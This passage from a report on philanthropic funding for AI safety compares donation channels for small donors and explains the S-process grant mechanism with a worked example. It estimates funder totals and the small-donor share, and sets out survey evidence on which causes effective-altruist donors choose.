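A small donor who does not want to wait for Giving What We Can, or to back a fund with no published grants, still has several choices. One is the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which is open and has a recent record of grants. Its report *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million and explains the purpose of each. The largest, $500,000, went to FAR.AI to develop tests of whether AI models manipulate people, for use by the European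 Union's AI Office. The smallest, $63,000, was for a public dashboard that lets policymakers compare test results from different laboratories.

Founders Pledge's researchers choose the fund's grants, and the fund tells donors more about them than most funds do. No outside evaluator has vouched for the fund. Giving What We Can intended to assess it in 2024 but still listed it as unevaluated in 2026. The fund also covers other catastrophic risks, so donors cannot be sure their money will go to AI. In October 2026, the fund supported talks about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons.

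A national fundraising group adds another organisation to the chain. A donor in Germany who gives through Effektiv Spenden chooses a cause or a recipient, and the evaluator or fund manager usually makes the more detailed decisions. The transfer may take a little longer than a direct payment, and most news about the results has to come from the final recipient. The main attraction is tax relief, because donors can often deduct a gift only if it goes to a recognised charity in their own country. For someone who pays tax at 40%, a deductible gift of €1,000 costs €600, so they could give about €1,670 for what a €1,000 gift would cost without relief. That difference is far larger than most platform fees.

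Manifund, a website where people post proposals and anyone can donate, gives the donor more control. A donor can support a specific project or, as the FTX Future Fund did, give money to a regrantor, who decides where it goes. Proposals and donations are public, so a donor can see what applicants plan and who else has supported them. Grants can go out within days. In 2026, the site had funded about 167 projects by 1 November.

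The difficulty is knowing which projects deserve support. A related programme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications for $1 million in 2026. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and it funded 33, at an average of about $30,000. Someone with $1,000 to give cannot reasonably read hundreds of proposals, so they have to rely on personal knowledge of a few applicants, other people's comments or a regrantor.

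Giving directly to an organisation avoids intermediaries and their delays. The donor chooses the recipient and learns about it from whatever it publishes. For example, COAI Research's *Help keep humanity in charge of AI development* appeals for two doctoral positions at €90,000 each and €30,000 for running costs. COAI is a registered German non-profit, so German taxpayers can deduct their gifts without going through a fundraising group. A gift of €1,000 would cover about 0.5% of the €210,000 target.

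EA Funds argues that most individuals would do better to give through a fund. Individuals tend to hear about organisations with communications staff and established networks, which often need more money least, while grantmakers see thousands of applications and can talk to other funders. The argument is plausible, though EA Funds runs funds and so has an interest in making it. It also accepts that some well-connected donors can find better opportunities themselves.

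Donors can also use the judgement of a large funder's advisers without joining a fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists where the Fund calculated its evaluators would have sent an extra $5 million or $15 million after that round. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would have received $780,000 of the $5 million or $950,000 of the $15 million. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have gone from $220,000 to $1.21 million. The evaluators evidently thought METR could use much more money before additional donations would do more good elsewhere. Other donors may have filled some of these gaps since then.

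### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

These figures came from the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses it to advise Jaan Tallinn and other funders, and Lightcone Commons has adapted it. The process is meant to help funders use advice from experts who disagree. It is also meant to help funders coordinate when several like the same project, since each may otherwise leave it to the others, or they may all fund it and give it too much.

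Evaluators, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls recommenders, start by estimating how much good the first dollar would do at each project and how quickly the value of additional dollars would fall. Funders make similar estimates for the evaluators, deciding how much money to entrust to one before another seems a better choice. A computer program then simulates the grants. In the version that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes, the evaluators take turns, and the program gives each one's next dollars to the project that evaluator values most at that point. The evaluators discuss their main disagreements, revise their estimates and run the simulation again. The funders can then adjust the final amounts.

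Lightcone Commons asks for the same information in the form of a "funding order", a list of what to fund first and how much to give each item before moving to the next. Funders who support the same evaluator split the cost in proportion to their total budgets, as do evaluators who support the same project. If one wants to give more than the other, they share the cost up to the lower amount, and the one willing to give more pays the rest.

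In an invented example, Ann has $200,000 to give, Bill has $100,000, and they can follow two evaluators, Yusuf and Zoe. Ann wants Yusuf to control $150,000 before any of her money goes to Zoe, while Bill trusts only Yusuf. Ann and Bill fund Yusuf's first $150,000 in proportion to their own budgets, so she gives $100,000 and he gives $50,000. Bill's remaining $50,000 also goes to Yusuf, and Ann's remaining $100,000 goes to Zoe. Yusuf now controls $200,000 and Zoe controls $100,000.

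The evaluators consider a research lab, a policy group and a training course. Each evaluator scores the value of the first dollar given to each project and estimates how much money would lower that score by one point.

| Project | Yusuf's score for the first dollar | Yusuf's score falls one point per | Zoe's score for the first dollar | Zoe's score falls one point per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10 | $25,000 | 8 | $30,000 |
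| Policy group | 8 | $20,000 | 4 | $20,000 |
| Training course | 3 | $20,000 | 12 | $10,000 |

Yusuf starts with the lab. After it has received $50,000, his score for it drops from 10 to 8, level with the policy group, and he then funds both. His money runs out when the lab has $150,000, the policy group has $80,000, and another dollar to either scores 4. He never funds the course, because even its first dollar scores only 3. Zoe starts with the course and later adds the lab. Her money runs out when the course has $70,000 and her score for both projects is 5. She would fund the lab only up to $90,000.

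Both evaluators want the lab to have at least $90,000, so they split that amount two to one, in line with their budgets, with Yusuf paying $60,000 and Zoe $30,000. Yusuf then pays the lab's last $60,000 alone. The next table traces the money back to Ann and Bill, assuming that each of them contributed half of every dollar in Yusuf's budget.

| Project | Grant | From Yusuf's budget | From Zoe's budget | Ann pays | Bill pays |
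|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | $150,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Policy group | $80,000 | $80,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Training course | $70,000 | $0 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| Total | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |

If Yusuf and Zoe had instead spent the same budgets without knowing about each other, he would have given the lab about $133,000 and she would have given it $45,000. The lab would have received about $178,000, more than either of them thought it should have, while the policy group and the course would have received about $28,000 less combined.

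A project needs only one enthusiast. In the example, Zoe's support is enough to get the course funded, although Yusuf thinks little of it. The fund designed the process this way because averaging opinions would favour projects that everyone found acceptable but nobody strongly supported. In the 2024 round, the Charter Cities Institute received a recommendation of $119,000 from one of the three groups of evaluators and nothing from the others, even though two evaluators publicly disowned the grant. The fund does give the average some weight. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), an imaginary evaluator whose views were the average of everyone's directed $1.69 million of the $19 million in that round.

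Funders keep a great deal of power because they decide which evaluators to follow. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its Freedom Track, a group of evaluators who focus on preventing concentrations of power, to direct $2 million to $4 million. The track ended up directing $31.2 million, almost half of the main round. The company that runs the process also has influence. It did not carry forward some applications that evaluators had recommended, and its chief executive admitted that the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from evaluators.

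Evaluating applications is also hard work. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), written by an evaluator in four of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, reports that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications and that evaluators were supposed to spend about 30 hours on it. That is about nine minutes per application, before any time for meetings. The evaluator always spent longer, sometimes several times longer, and still felt rushed. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their own field, which should help, though a project in an unpopular field might then get little attention.

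Long funding rounds are also a problem for applicants. A round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months. Lightcone Commons planned to give its first answers two months after the deadline and now aims to hold a round every month.

### Foundation staff and regrantors

Most large foundations let their own staff decide which projects to fund. At Coefficient Giving, programme staff usually look for promising work themselves, although staff in some programmes accept applications and promise a decision within three months. Employees can spend weeks on a large grant, stay in touch with the recipient and fit the grant into a wider plan. In the S-process, by contrast, an evaluator may leave after one round, and nobody has to produce a coherent overall plan. The drawback of relying on staff is that a project may have no second chance at a foundation if the relevant team isn't interested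 in it.

The public also sees only part of what staff decide. Coefficient Giving announced a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution in July 2026, but Manifund found that the grant was missing from Coefficient's public grants database. In the S-process, funders and evaluators can usually read one another's reasoning, but outsiders mostly see just the final amounts.

Regrantors work faster because they don't have to convince anyone else. They suit small, urgent grants to people they know, for which a foundation's investigation might cost more than the grant. Manifund's Falcon Fund, led by the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch, aims to decide within about a week on grants that are mostly between $25,000 and $150,000. A small donor can add to a regrantor's budget, but where the money goes then depends on one person's contacts and judgement, with no colleague to catch a mistake.

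Lightcone Commons tries to combine this speed with a later check. Funders can give an individual a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 from the round goes back into the individual's budget. An individual whose choices rarely win the other evaluators' support will therefore run out of money unless a funder provides more.

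The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses individual judgement at an earlier stage. About 40 people, called speculators, each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants, and most recipients get the money within a month of approval. A speculator's grant also guarantees the project a place in the next full round. According to the fund, more than 95% of the applications its evaluators considered in past rounds had already received one of these grants. Evaluators can add a project that no speculator supported, but they rarely do, so a project usually needs a speculator's support before the evaluators will consider it.

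## How much money goes to AI safety, and how much of it comes from small donors?

Philanthropic funders gave AI safety roughly $570 million in 2025, and they may commit more than three times as much in 2026. Small donors probably supplied between 0.6% and 4% of the 2025 total. Nobody collects official statistics, so both 2025 figures come from adding up what funders publish and estimating the rest.

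The table below uses figures from Manifund's list of funders as of 1 November 2026. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also supports animal welfare, and Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund uses money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. BlueDot Impact trains people to work on AI safety and began making grants at scale in 2026. The GTR AI Safety Fund belongs to a foundation co-founded by the German technology investor Jan Beckers, who has committed €50 million over three to seven years.

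| Funder | 2025 | Type of figure | 2026 (expected) | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | Published | $1B | Target |
| OpenAI Foundation (AI resilience) | $0 | None recorded | $250M | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | Reported | $200M | Target |
| Macroscopic | $30M | Reported | $100M | Target (upper limit) |
| Astralis Foundation | – | Not published | $100M | Target |
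| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | Published | $64M | Published |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | Not yet open | $45M | Estimate |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | Estimate | $40M | Estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | Reported | $20M | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | under $0.1M | Published | $11M | Estimate |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | Not published | $10M | Estimate |
| Manifund | $6M | Published | $8M | Estimate |
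| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1.2M | Published | $4M | Estimate |
| Total | about $566M | | about $1.85B | |

"Published" figures come from the funder's own records of its grants or recommendations. "Reported" figures are totals stated without such a record. The estimates include projections from part of a year.

The 2025 figures are much more reliable than the 2026 ones. About 80% of the 2025 total is published grants and recommendations. For 2026, funders had published only about $367 million of these by the start of November, a fifth of the total predicted in the table.

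Funders' predictions have also been both too low and too high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of Jed McCaleb, who supported MIRI in 2013, announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund believes the money never materialised, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website.

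Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, warned that the organisation's AI grants might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to start new organisations. Six months later, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

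Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and, if the targets are met, 54% of the 2026 total. Its main backers' share of the field is larger, because Dustin Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, nearly as much as Jaan Tallinn, and helps fund Lightcone Commons.

### The small-donor share

Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) has one of the clearest records of small donations to the field. Longview's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) reports that 2,171 people gave the fund $1.5 million in 2025. That is less than 0.4% of the $409 million on Coefficient Giving's lists. At the fund's average gift of about $690, matching Coefficient would take about 590,000 donors, nearly seven times as many people as gave through the whole effective giving network that year.

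Other channels mix small donors' money with larger gifts or do not report it, so the next table gives a low and a high figure for each.

| Channel | Published figure for 2025 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Challenges Fund | $1.5M raised for AI, biological and nuclear risks | $1M | $1.5M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M granted | $0.5M | $3M |
| Manifund | $5.9M donated | $0.5M | $4M |
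| National fundraising groups | $64M raised for all causes | $0.5M | $3M |
| Direct gifts to AI safety organisations | No total | $1M | $10M |
| Total | | $3.5M | $21.5M |

The low figure for the Emerging Challenges Fund assumes that a third of its money went to biological and nuclear risks. The high figure for the Long-Term Future Fund allows for donations it received but did not spend, since it still had $3.7 million when it closed in 2026.

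Much of Manifund's money comes from large donors, so the high figure excludes the $1.75 million that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave through the site in 2025. The low figure is based on the assumption that other large donors supplied most of the rest. For national groups, the assumption is that about 1% to 5% of what they raised went to AI safety through other routes.

Direct gifts are the biggest unknown. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, receives donations from individuals but names only those who give $70,000 or more, according to its *Funders* page. The low estimate of $1 million for the whole field is cautious, because MIRI alone raised almost that much from 348 donors and their matching funds in the winter of 2018. The high estimate of $10 million is generous, because it would take about 14,500 donors giving $690 each, equal to a sixth of the number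 who give through the effective giving network.

Dividing these totals by the field's income gives a range of 0.6% to 4%. A reasonable guess is about 2%, or a little over $10 million.

Moore's figures for the effective giving network offer a rough check. Excluding Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, the network's organisations moved about $490 million in 2025, of which about 20%, or $98 million, went to global catastrophic risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview and Astralis together moved at least $70 million, most of it presumably for those risks. That leaves about $28 million for Founders Pledge, the Navigation Fund, EA Funds and the national groups, whose supporters include many wealthy people. Moore rounds heavily and does not count gifts that people send straight to charities, so these figures cannot narrow the range, but they give no sign of a large overlooked sum from small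 donors.

Small donors' share is probably falling. If they give the same amount in 2026 and the larger funders meet their targets, it will drop to between 0.2% and 1.2%. Two of the public funds in the table closed during the year, which makes a sudden rise in small donations less likely.

Despite these low percentages, most of the field's money comes from individuals, namely Moskovitz and Tuna, Tallinn, the Schmidts and Beckers. Four rich people on Epoch AI's list gave it $1.3 million in total in 2025, not far short of what 2,171 people gave to the Emerging Challenges Fund.

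### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for the same funder and year can differ by a factor of two or more. In November 2025, Longview Philanthropy said it had directed over $50 million that year. A staff member later put the total at over $60 million, the figure Manifund uses. Longview's *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*, a job advertisement from spring 2026, gives more than $70 million, and another advertisement that August gave more than $75 million. Moore's figure is about $30 million.

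Timing explains part of the gap, because the November figure left out the last weeks of the year, when many people donate. Differing definitions probably explain more of it. Moore counts only money that donors pay into an organisation's own accounts, which would exclude grants that Longview's clients make directly to charities on its advice. Longview's spring advertisement describes the same $70 million both as money it "directed" and as money it "advised on".

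Longview also funds work on nuclear weapons and on whether AI systems could be sentient, so none of these figures is for AI safety alone. Longview's entry in the first table is therefore probably too high.

Forecasts for Longview have varied even more. In July 2026 Manifund noticed that the total for AI on Longview's website had risen from $89 million at the end of the previous year to $266 million in June. It doubled the increase to cover a full year, which gives about $354 million. By November Manifund was instead using Longview's earlier target of $200 million, although Longview had taken down the page that stated it.

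The total also depends on whether one counts money when a fund receives it or when the fund pays it out. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that this private fund raised $20 million in its first nine months and disbursed $11.1 million. Either figure is a fair measure of the fund's size, but adding one fund's income to another fund's grants gives a total that means very little.

Double counting inflates the overall total only slightly. Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot makes its own grants, so the same dollar can appear in both rows of the table. The Long-Term Future Fund's contribution to Lightcone Commons probably appears twice as well. The overlaps visible in Manifund's figures come to less than 1% of the 2026 total. They matter more for small channels such as Manifund, where the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund supplied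 30% of all money donated in 2025.

Missing grants are a more serious problem. In the autumn, Coefficient Giving's two public lists showed $287 million for 2026, less than it had committed in August alone. The lists left out the $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for the technical AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Including these three grants, which total over $240 million, would nearly double the published figure.

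Funders also revise their records of past years. Coefficient Giving's list for projects that span several catastrophic risks showed $97 million for 2025 in mid-September 2026 and $85 million two weeks later, presumably because staff moved some grants to another year or category. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million since 2017, while a chart in EA Funds' data shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million. A fall in the latest year's grants may therefore mean only that staff have not finished entering them.

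Manifund has tried to fill such gaps with Trace, a database of AI safety grants. *Announcing Trace* put the total at $2.8 billion in August 2026, and by November it had reached $3.5 billion. Some of the increase was new money, but Manifund's staff also keep finding older grants. *Trace* warns that AI assigns most of the cause labels and that the totals for funders that report nothing are best guesses. For example, it lists $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund since the fund began, but identified grants make up only 9% of that.

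Multi-year commitments can distort annual figures even when every grant is public. Coefficient Giving announced $68 million for Epoch AI over three years, and Epoch's list of funders included a payment of $22.7 million in October 2026, about a third of the total. Counting the full commitment in 2026 would make that year's funding from the grant look three times as large as it was. The 2025 total in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* has the same problem, because most of it appears to come from the three-year grant of about $28.7 million that Longterm Wiki lists.

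By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and approved agreements worth over $750 million, but it had paid out less than $200 million. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Coefficient Giving's billion dollars for 2026 also consists of commitments, and grantees will spend part of it in 2027 or later.

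Finally, funders disagree about what counts as AI safety. In 2025, Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical research alone, $351 million including security work and training for the field, or $409 million based on the sum of its two public lists. Its plans for 2026 are also unclear. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a Coefficient staff member expected about that much for AI from Good Ventures alone, plus more from dozens of other funders that Coefficient advises.

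A broader definition would include funders with quite different aims. Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) reports that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave more than $75 million in AI grants in 2025, for projects such as farming advice for smallholders and better forecasts for medical aid. Counting these grants would raise the year's total by 13%, although few people would call this work AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's programme is harder to classify, because "AI resilience" includes defences against biological threats and research on how AI affects young people.

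### How the money divides between AI and other catastrophic risks

AI receives most of the money for reducing global catastrophic risks. Moore estimates that work on these risks received about 30% of the network's $2 billion in 2025, or $600 million, up from about 20% of a smaller total in 2024. Coefficient Giving supplied roughly $500 million of the 2025 money. Its $351 million for AI would be about 70% of that $500 million, and its $65 million for biosecurity about 13%. The rest went to projects that address several risks at once and to other work.

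Coefficient Giving's biosecurity funding has grown almost as fast as its AI funding, though from a much lower base. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and had passed $150 million by September 2026. AI received $5.60 for every dollar that went to biosecurity in 2024 and $5.40 in 2025. The two fields also overlap, so some grants could reasonably be counted as either. In 2025, for example, the Emerging Challenges Fund supported research on whether AI could make biological weapons easier to develop.

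Nuclear risk receives far less money. Longview, with four specialist grantmakers, expected to become the largest funder of nuclear weapons policy in 2026. In 2025 it helped launch a $10 million consortium to revive nuclear philanthropy, which was one of its main achievements in the field that year. By comparison, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after their first conversation. The Carnegie Corporation of New York gives more than $30 million a year to promote international peace and security, but that covers more than nuclear weapons.

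People who work on catastrophic risks disagree about whether AI's growth has come at the expense of other causes. Some point to organisations that have shrunk or closed. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, had to make deep cuts. CSER in Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute have also shrunk, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute has closed, though not explicitly for lack of money. Others point to Open Philanthropy's grant records, in which spending on AI rose up to 2025 while spending on other catastrophic risks stayed close to its level of the previous five years.

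Both accounts can be true. The spending on other risks in Open Philanthropy's records went mainly to pandemics and related science, so it could hold steady, and later grow quickly, without any of it reaching a group that studies food supplies after a nuclear war. The records also left out other funders, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Those other funders do not seem to have made up the difference. Outside Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, the share of the network's money that went to catastrophic risks fell from about 30% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, but the total grew, so the amount for these risks stayed at around $100 million. An organisation that Coefficient chose not to fund was therefore competing for about as much money as before, and much of it was for AI. These figures omit Macroscopic and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but both concentrate on AI or on causes other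 than catastrophic risk.

Biosecurity funding has clearly grown, and nuclear policy has gained a committed funder in Longview, so the evidence does not support a general decline in funding for non-AI causes. The losses seem to have been in broader research into catastrophic risk, which already had few large supporters.

### How AI safety compares with other spending

AI safety is still a very small part of philanthropy. Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) estimates that individuals, foundations, companies and bequests gave US charities $617.2 billion in 2025. The $566 million for AI safety equals about 0.09% of that, though some of the AI safety money came from or went to other countries. The $1.85 billion that funders may commit in 2026 would equal 0.3% of the 2025 total.

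Individuals gave $394.2 billion of the US total, or 64%. This includes gifts from the very rich, so it doesn't measure small donations. Even the high estimate of small donors' giving to AI safety, $21.5 million, equals only about $1 for every $18,000 that American individuals gave to charity.

Climate change is a closer comparison, because it is also a global problem on which governments and companies spend far more than philanthropists do. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that in 2024, foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to limit climate change. AI safety's total for 2025 was 3% to 5% of that. If the 2026 forecasts are right, AI safety funding will reach 10% to 16% of the 2024 climate figure.

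Estimates of climate funding also depend on which donors they count. ClimateWorks' *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* gives a figure of $6 billion for 2024, which appears to cover foundations but not individual donors. AI safety's 2025 total was about 9% of that narrower figure. Climate philanthropy grew by 30% in a year on this measure, but Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled in 2025 and may nearly triple in 2026.

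AI companies can spend more on one employee than a public fund collects from thousands of people. Coefficient Giving reports that some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at a large AI company. The Emerging Challenges Fund raised $1.5 million in 2025, which might not cover one such person's pay for a year. From August 2022 to its closure, the fund granted just over $3.5 million in total, according to Longview Philanthropy.

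Companies also support outside research on a scale that few AI safety funders can match. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia valued the commitment at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, which is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. This comparison somewhat overstates Nvidia's contribution, because computing power cannot pay salaries or rent.

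Government grants for AI safety research are closer in size to private grants. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for outside researchers, less than a tenth of the total in Coefficient Giving's lists for 2025. Some of that £27 million is private money from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. In the United States, two federal science agencies run AI Forge, which pays universities to study how to understand and control AI systems. A typical award in its second round is about $1.5 million for one year, as much as the Emerging Challenges Fund raised from all its donors in 2025.

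## Which causes do individual givers choose, and do they move towards AI safety?

Most individual donors in the effective giving network seem to choose global health. Effective altruists rank AI safety much higher when they say which problems deserve the most resources, but those answers come from a small and unusually committed group. Some people who began with global health have since moved to AI, including the head of the AI company Anthropic, but nobody has measured how common this is.

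Moore's estimates for 2025 show how much the split between causes depends on Coefficient Giving and GiveWell.

| Cause | All money moved | Coefficient Giving | Without Coefficient Giving | Without Coefficient Giving or GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | 35% | 70% | 40% |
| Global catastrophic risks | 30% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Climate change | 5% | – | 10% | 20% |
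| Other or unknown | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

About $98 million went to catastrophic risks, which is 10% of the total with GiveWell included and 20% without it. GiveWell gives only to global health, so leaving it out halves the total but doesn't change the amount for catastrophic risks.

### Why the shares fell

Both shares were higher in 2024, at 20% and 30%, and fell mainly because other causes grew. The next table leaves out Coefficient Giving and GiveWell. It applies the 2024 shares from Moore and Hoeijmakers to Moore's later estimate of that year's total.

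| Cause | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | $136M | $196M | +$60M |
| Climate change | $51M | $98M | +$47M |
| Animal welfare | $14M | $49M | +$35M |
| Global catastrophic risks | $102M | $98M | –$4M |
| Other or unknown | $37M | $49M | +$12M |
| Total | $340M | $490M | +$150M |

These sums are rounded shares multiplied by rounded totals, so any of them could be wrong by $20 million or more. They are precise enough to show that donations for catastrophic risks did not keep pace with total giving, but not whether those donations rose or fell slightly.

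One donor accounts for a good part of the growth in climate giving. Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, received about $50 million from an anonymous donor in 2025 and chose to spread the grants over two years. Its reported total still rose from about $10 million to $30 million.

With GiveWell included, the fall is mainly due to GiveWell's own growth. Excluding money from Coefficient, the amount GiveWell moved roughly doubled to $490 million. After the US government froze much of its foreign aid in January 2025, GiveWell approved 25 grants worth $53 million to meet urgent needs that the cuts created. The emergency may have drawn donors to global health, but when a reader asked Moore whether it explained the growth, he was unsure.

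Gaps in the data may also explain some of the fall. Macroscopic, which appears in the 2024 list with more than $30 million, did not report its figures for 2025. Longview's total dropped from over $50 million to about $30 million, though Longview itself reports much more. If we add back $50 million for the two and assume it all went to catastrophic risks, the 2025 share rises from 20% to about 27%. That is an upper limit, because Macroscopic also funds animal welfare.

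The share of the network's money going to catastrophic risk work probably rose by less than the reported change from 20% to 30%, because the categories changed. In 2024, Moore and Hoeijmakers classified about 10% of all money separately as going to "meta charities", which raise funds for other charities or build the movement. The 2025 breakdown has no such category. If all of that money had counted as catastrophic risk work, the 2024 share would already have been 30%. Even then, the amount would have grown, from at most $360 million to $600 million.

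### Wealthy donors outside the largest two

Of the $490 million moved by organisations other than the two largest, more than half came through five that serve or belong to very rich people. Founders Pledge, whose members are mostly entrepreneurs, moved about $180 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview about $30 million each, and the Navigation Fund and Astralis at least $10 million each. The national fundraising groups raised $64 million, or 13% of the $490 million.

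Their choices also show that "catastrophic risk" can mean something quite different from AI safety. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* describes a 2025 programme that focused on easing rivalry between the United States, Russia and China. The programme supported diplomatic channels and research, and only some of its grants dealt with AI.

### What smaller donors choose

Effektiv Spenden, Germany's main effective giving platform, raised €18.86 million from more than 9,000 people in 2021. Development charities received 56% of the money, climate charities 22% and animal charities 19%. Only 3%, less than €600,000, went to reducing existential risk or building the effective altruism movement.

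Donors who gave at least €100,000 supplied 58% of the money, so even these figures reflect the choices of some wealthy people. The other donors gave about €7.9 million. Even if all the money for existential risk and movement-building had come from them, it would have been only 7% of what they gave. The figures are five years old, and the share may well be higher now because AI has become far more prominent.

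Many of these donors had little connection to effective altruism. In Effektiv Spenden's surveys, 29% had never heard of it before, 47% knew something about it and 24% knew it well. People who come to a donation platform to help the poor or limit climate change may never have considered giving to AI research.

Effective Altruism New Zealand, a smaller group, had a different mix. Its *Over $3M raised in 2024/25 FY* lists over NZ$978,000 for global health, almost NZ$150,000 for the long-term future and just over NZ$25,000 for animals. Global health therefore received about 85% of the allocated money. Another NZ$1.8 million had not yet been allocated, and the group expected most of it to go to AI safety, animal welfare or both. Depending on how that money is split, AI safety could end up well ahead of global health or far behind it.

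Giving What We Can's records cover more people. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that about 20,000 donors and pledgers record more than $80 million in donations a year, an average of roughly $4,000 each. The largest share of the pledge money comes from people who give between $10,000 and $100,000. These donors are well off, but most are still small donors by the definition used here.

Very large gifts can distort these records too. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, sorted donations by cause by classifying the charities that received the most and a random sample of the others. He left out some of the largest donors, including one who gave $10 million to a climate fund. The analysis covered only about $23 million from people without a pledge, so that gift alone would have made climate change about 30% of their total.

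Whitfield also found that pledgers mostly follow expert advice. His best guess is that 82.5% of the donations they recorded went to highly effective programmes, broadly those that an impact-focused evaluator recommends or funds. The 100 most popular recipients received 78% of the money. Following expert advice probably favours global health over AI safety, which has few published recommendations.

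### What people say is most important

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, regularly surveys people who identify with effective altruism. About 1,850 people answered the questions on causes in 2024. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that 35% called AI risk a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. About 70% rated each of these two causes as a top or near-top priority. Animal welfare was a top priority for 21% and biosecurity for 15%.

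The survey also asked people how they would divide the movement's resources. The next table compares their average answer with two records of actual giving. In the table, causes that help people now include climate change, and Effektiv Spenden's long-term giving includes movement-building.

| Cause | Preferred split, 2024 survey | Network without its two largest organisations, 2025 | Effektiv Spenden, 2021 |
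|---|---|---|---|
| People now | 37% | 60% | 78% |
| Long-term future and catastrophic risks | 35% | 20% | 3% |
| Animals now | 24% | 10% | 19% |

The gap does not prove that people fail to act on their beliefs. Roughly 86,000 people gave through the network in 2025 and fewer than 2,000 answered the survey, so the donors and respondents are largely different people. The question was also about the whole movement's resources, not the respondent's own donations.

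A donor can want more spent on AI safety and still give to another cause without contradiction. With Coefficient Giving's large grants included, catastrophic risks receive 30% of the network's funding, close to the 35% that respondents preferred. Animal welfare receives 10%, while respondents preferred 24%. A donor who wanted to bring the overall split closer to respondents' average preference would therefore do better to give to animal welfare than to AI safety.

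More engaged members of the movement favour AI safety more than others do. Respondents who considered themselves highly engaged would give 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged respondents would give 29.7% to longtermist causes and 45.8% to helping people in the near term. In Pedersen and Moss's analysis, engagement predicted people's priorities better than age, gender or the year they joined.

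People who rated AI highly as a cause were also more willing to support projects with a small chance of a large success, and to accept a greater chance of achieving nothing. They tended to give more weight to the distant future too. But average support for longtermism fell slightly between 2022 and 2024 while concern about AI rose, so longtermism probably does not explain the rise.

### Why other causes attract more donors

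Donors seem to be attracted by a personal connection and by a beneficiary they can picture, and AI safety lacks both. *Sympathy and callousness*, a 2007 paper by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, tested whether people give more when they can picture the beneficiary. The researchers paid people $5 to fill in a questionnaire, then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who saw both gave $1.43.

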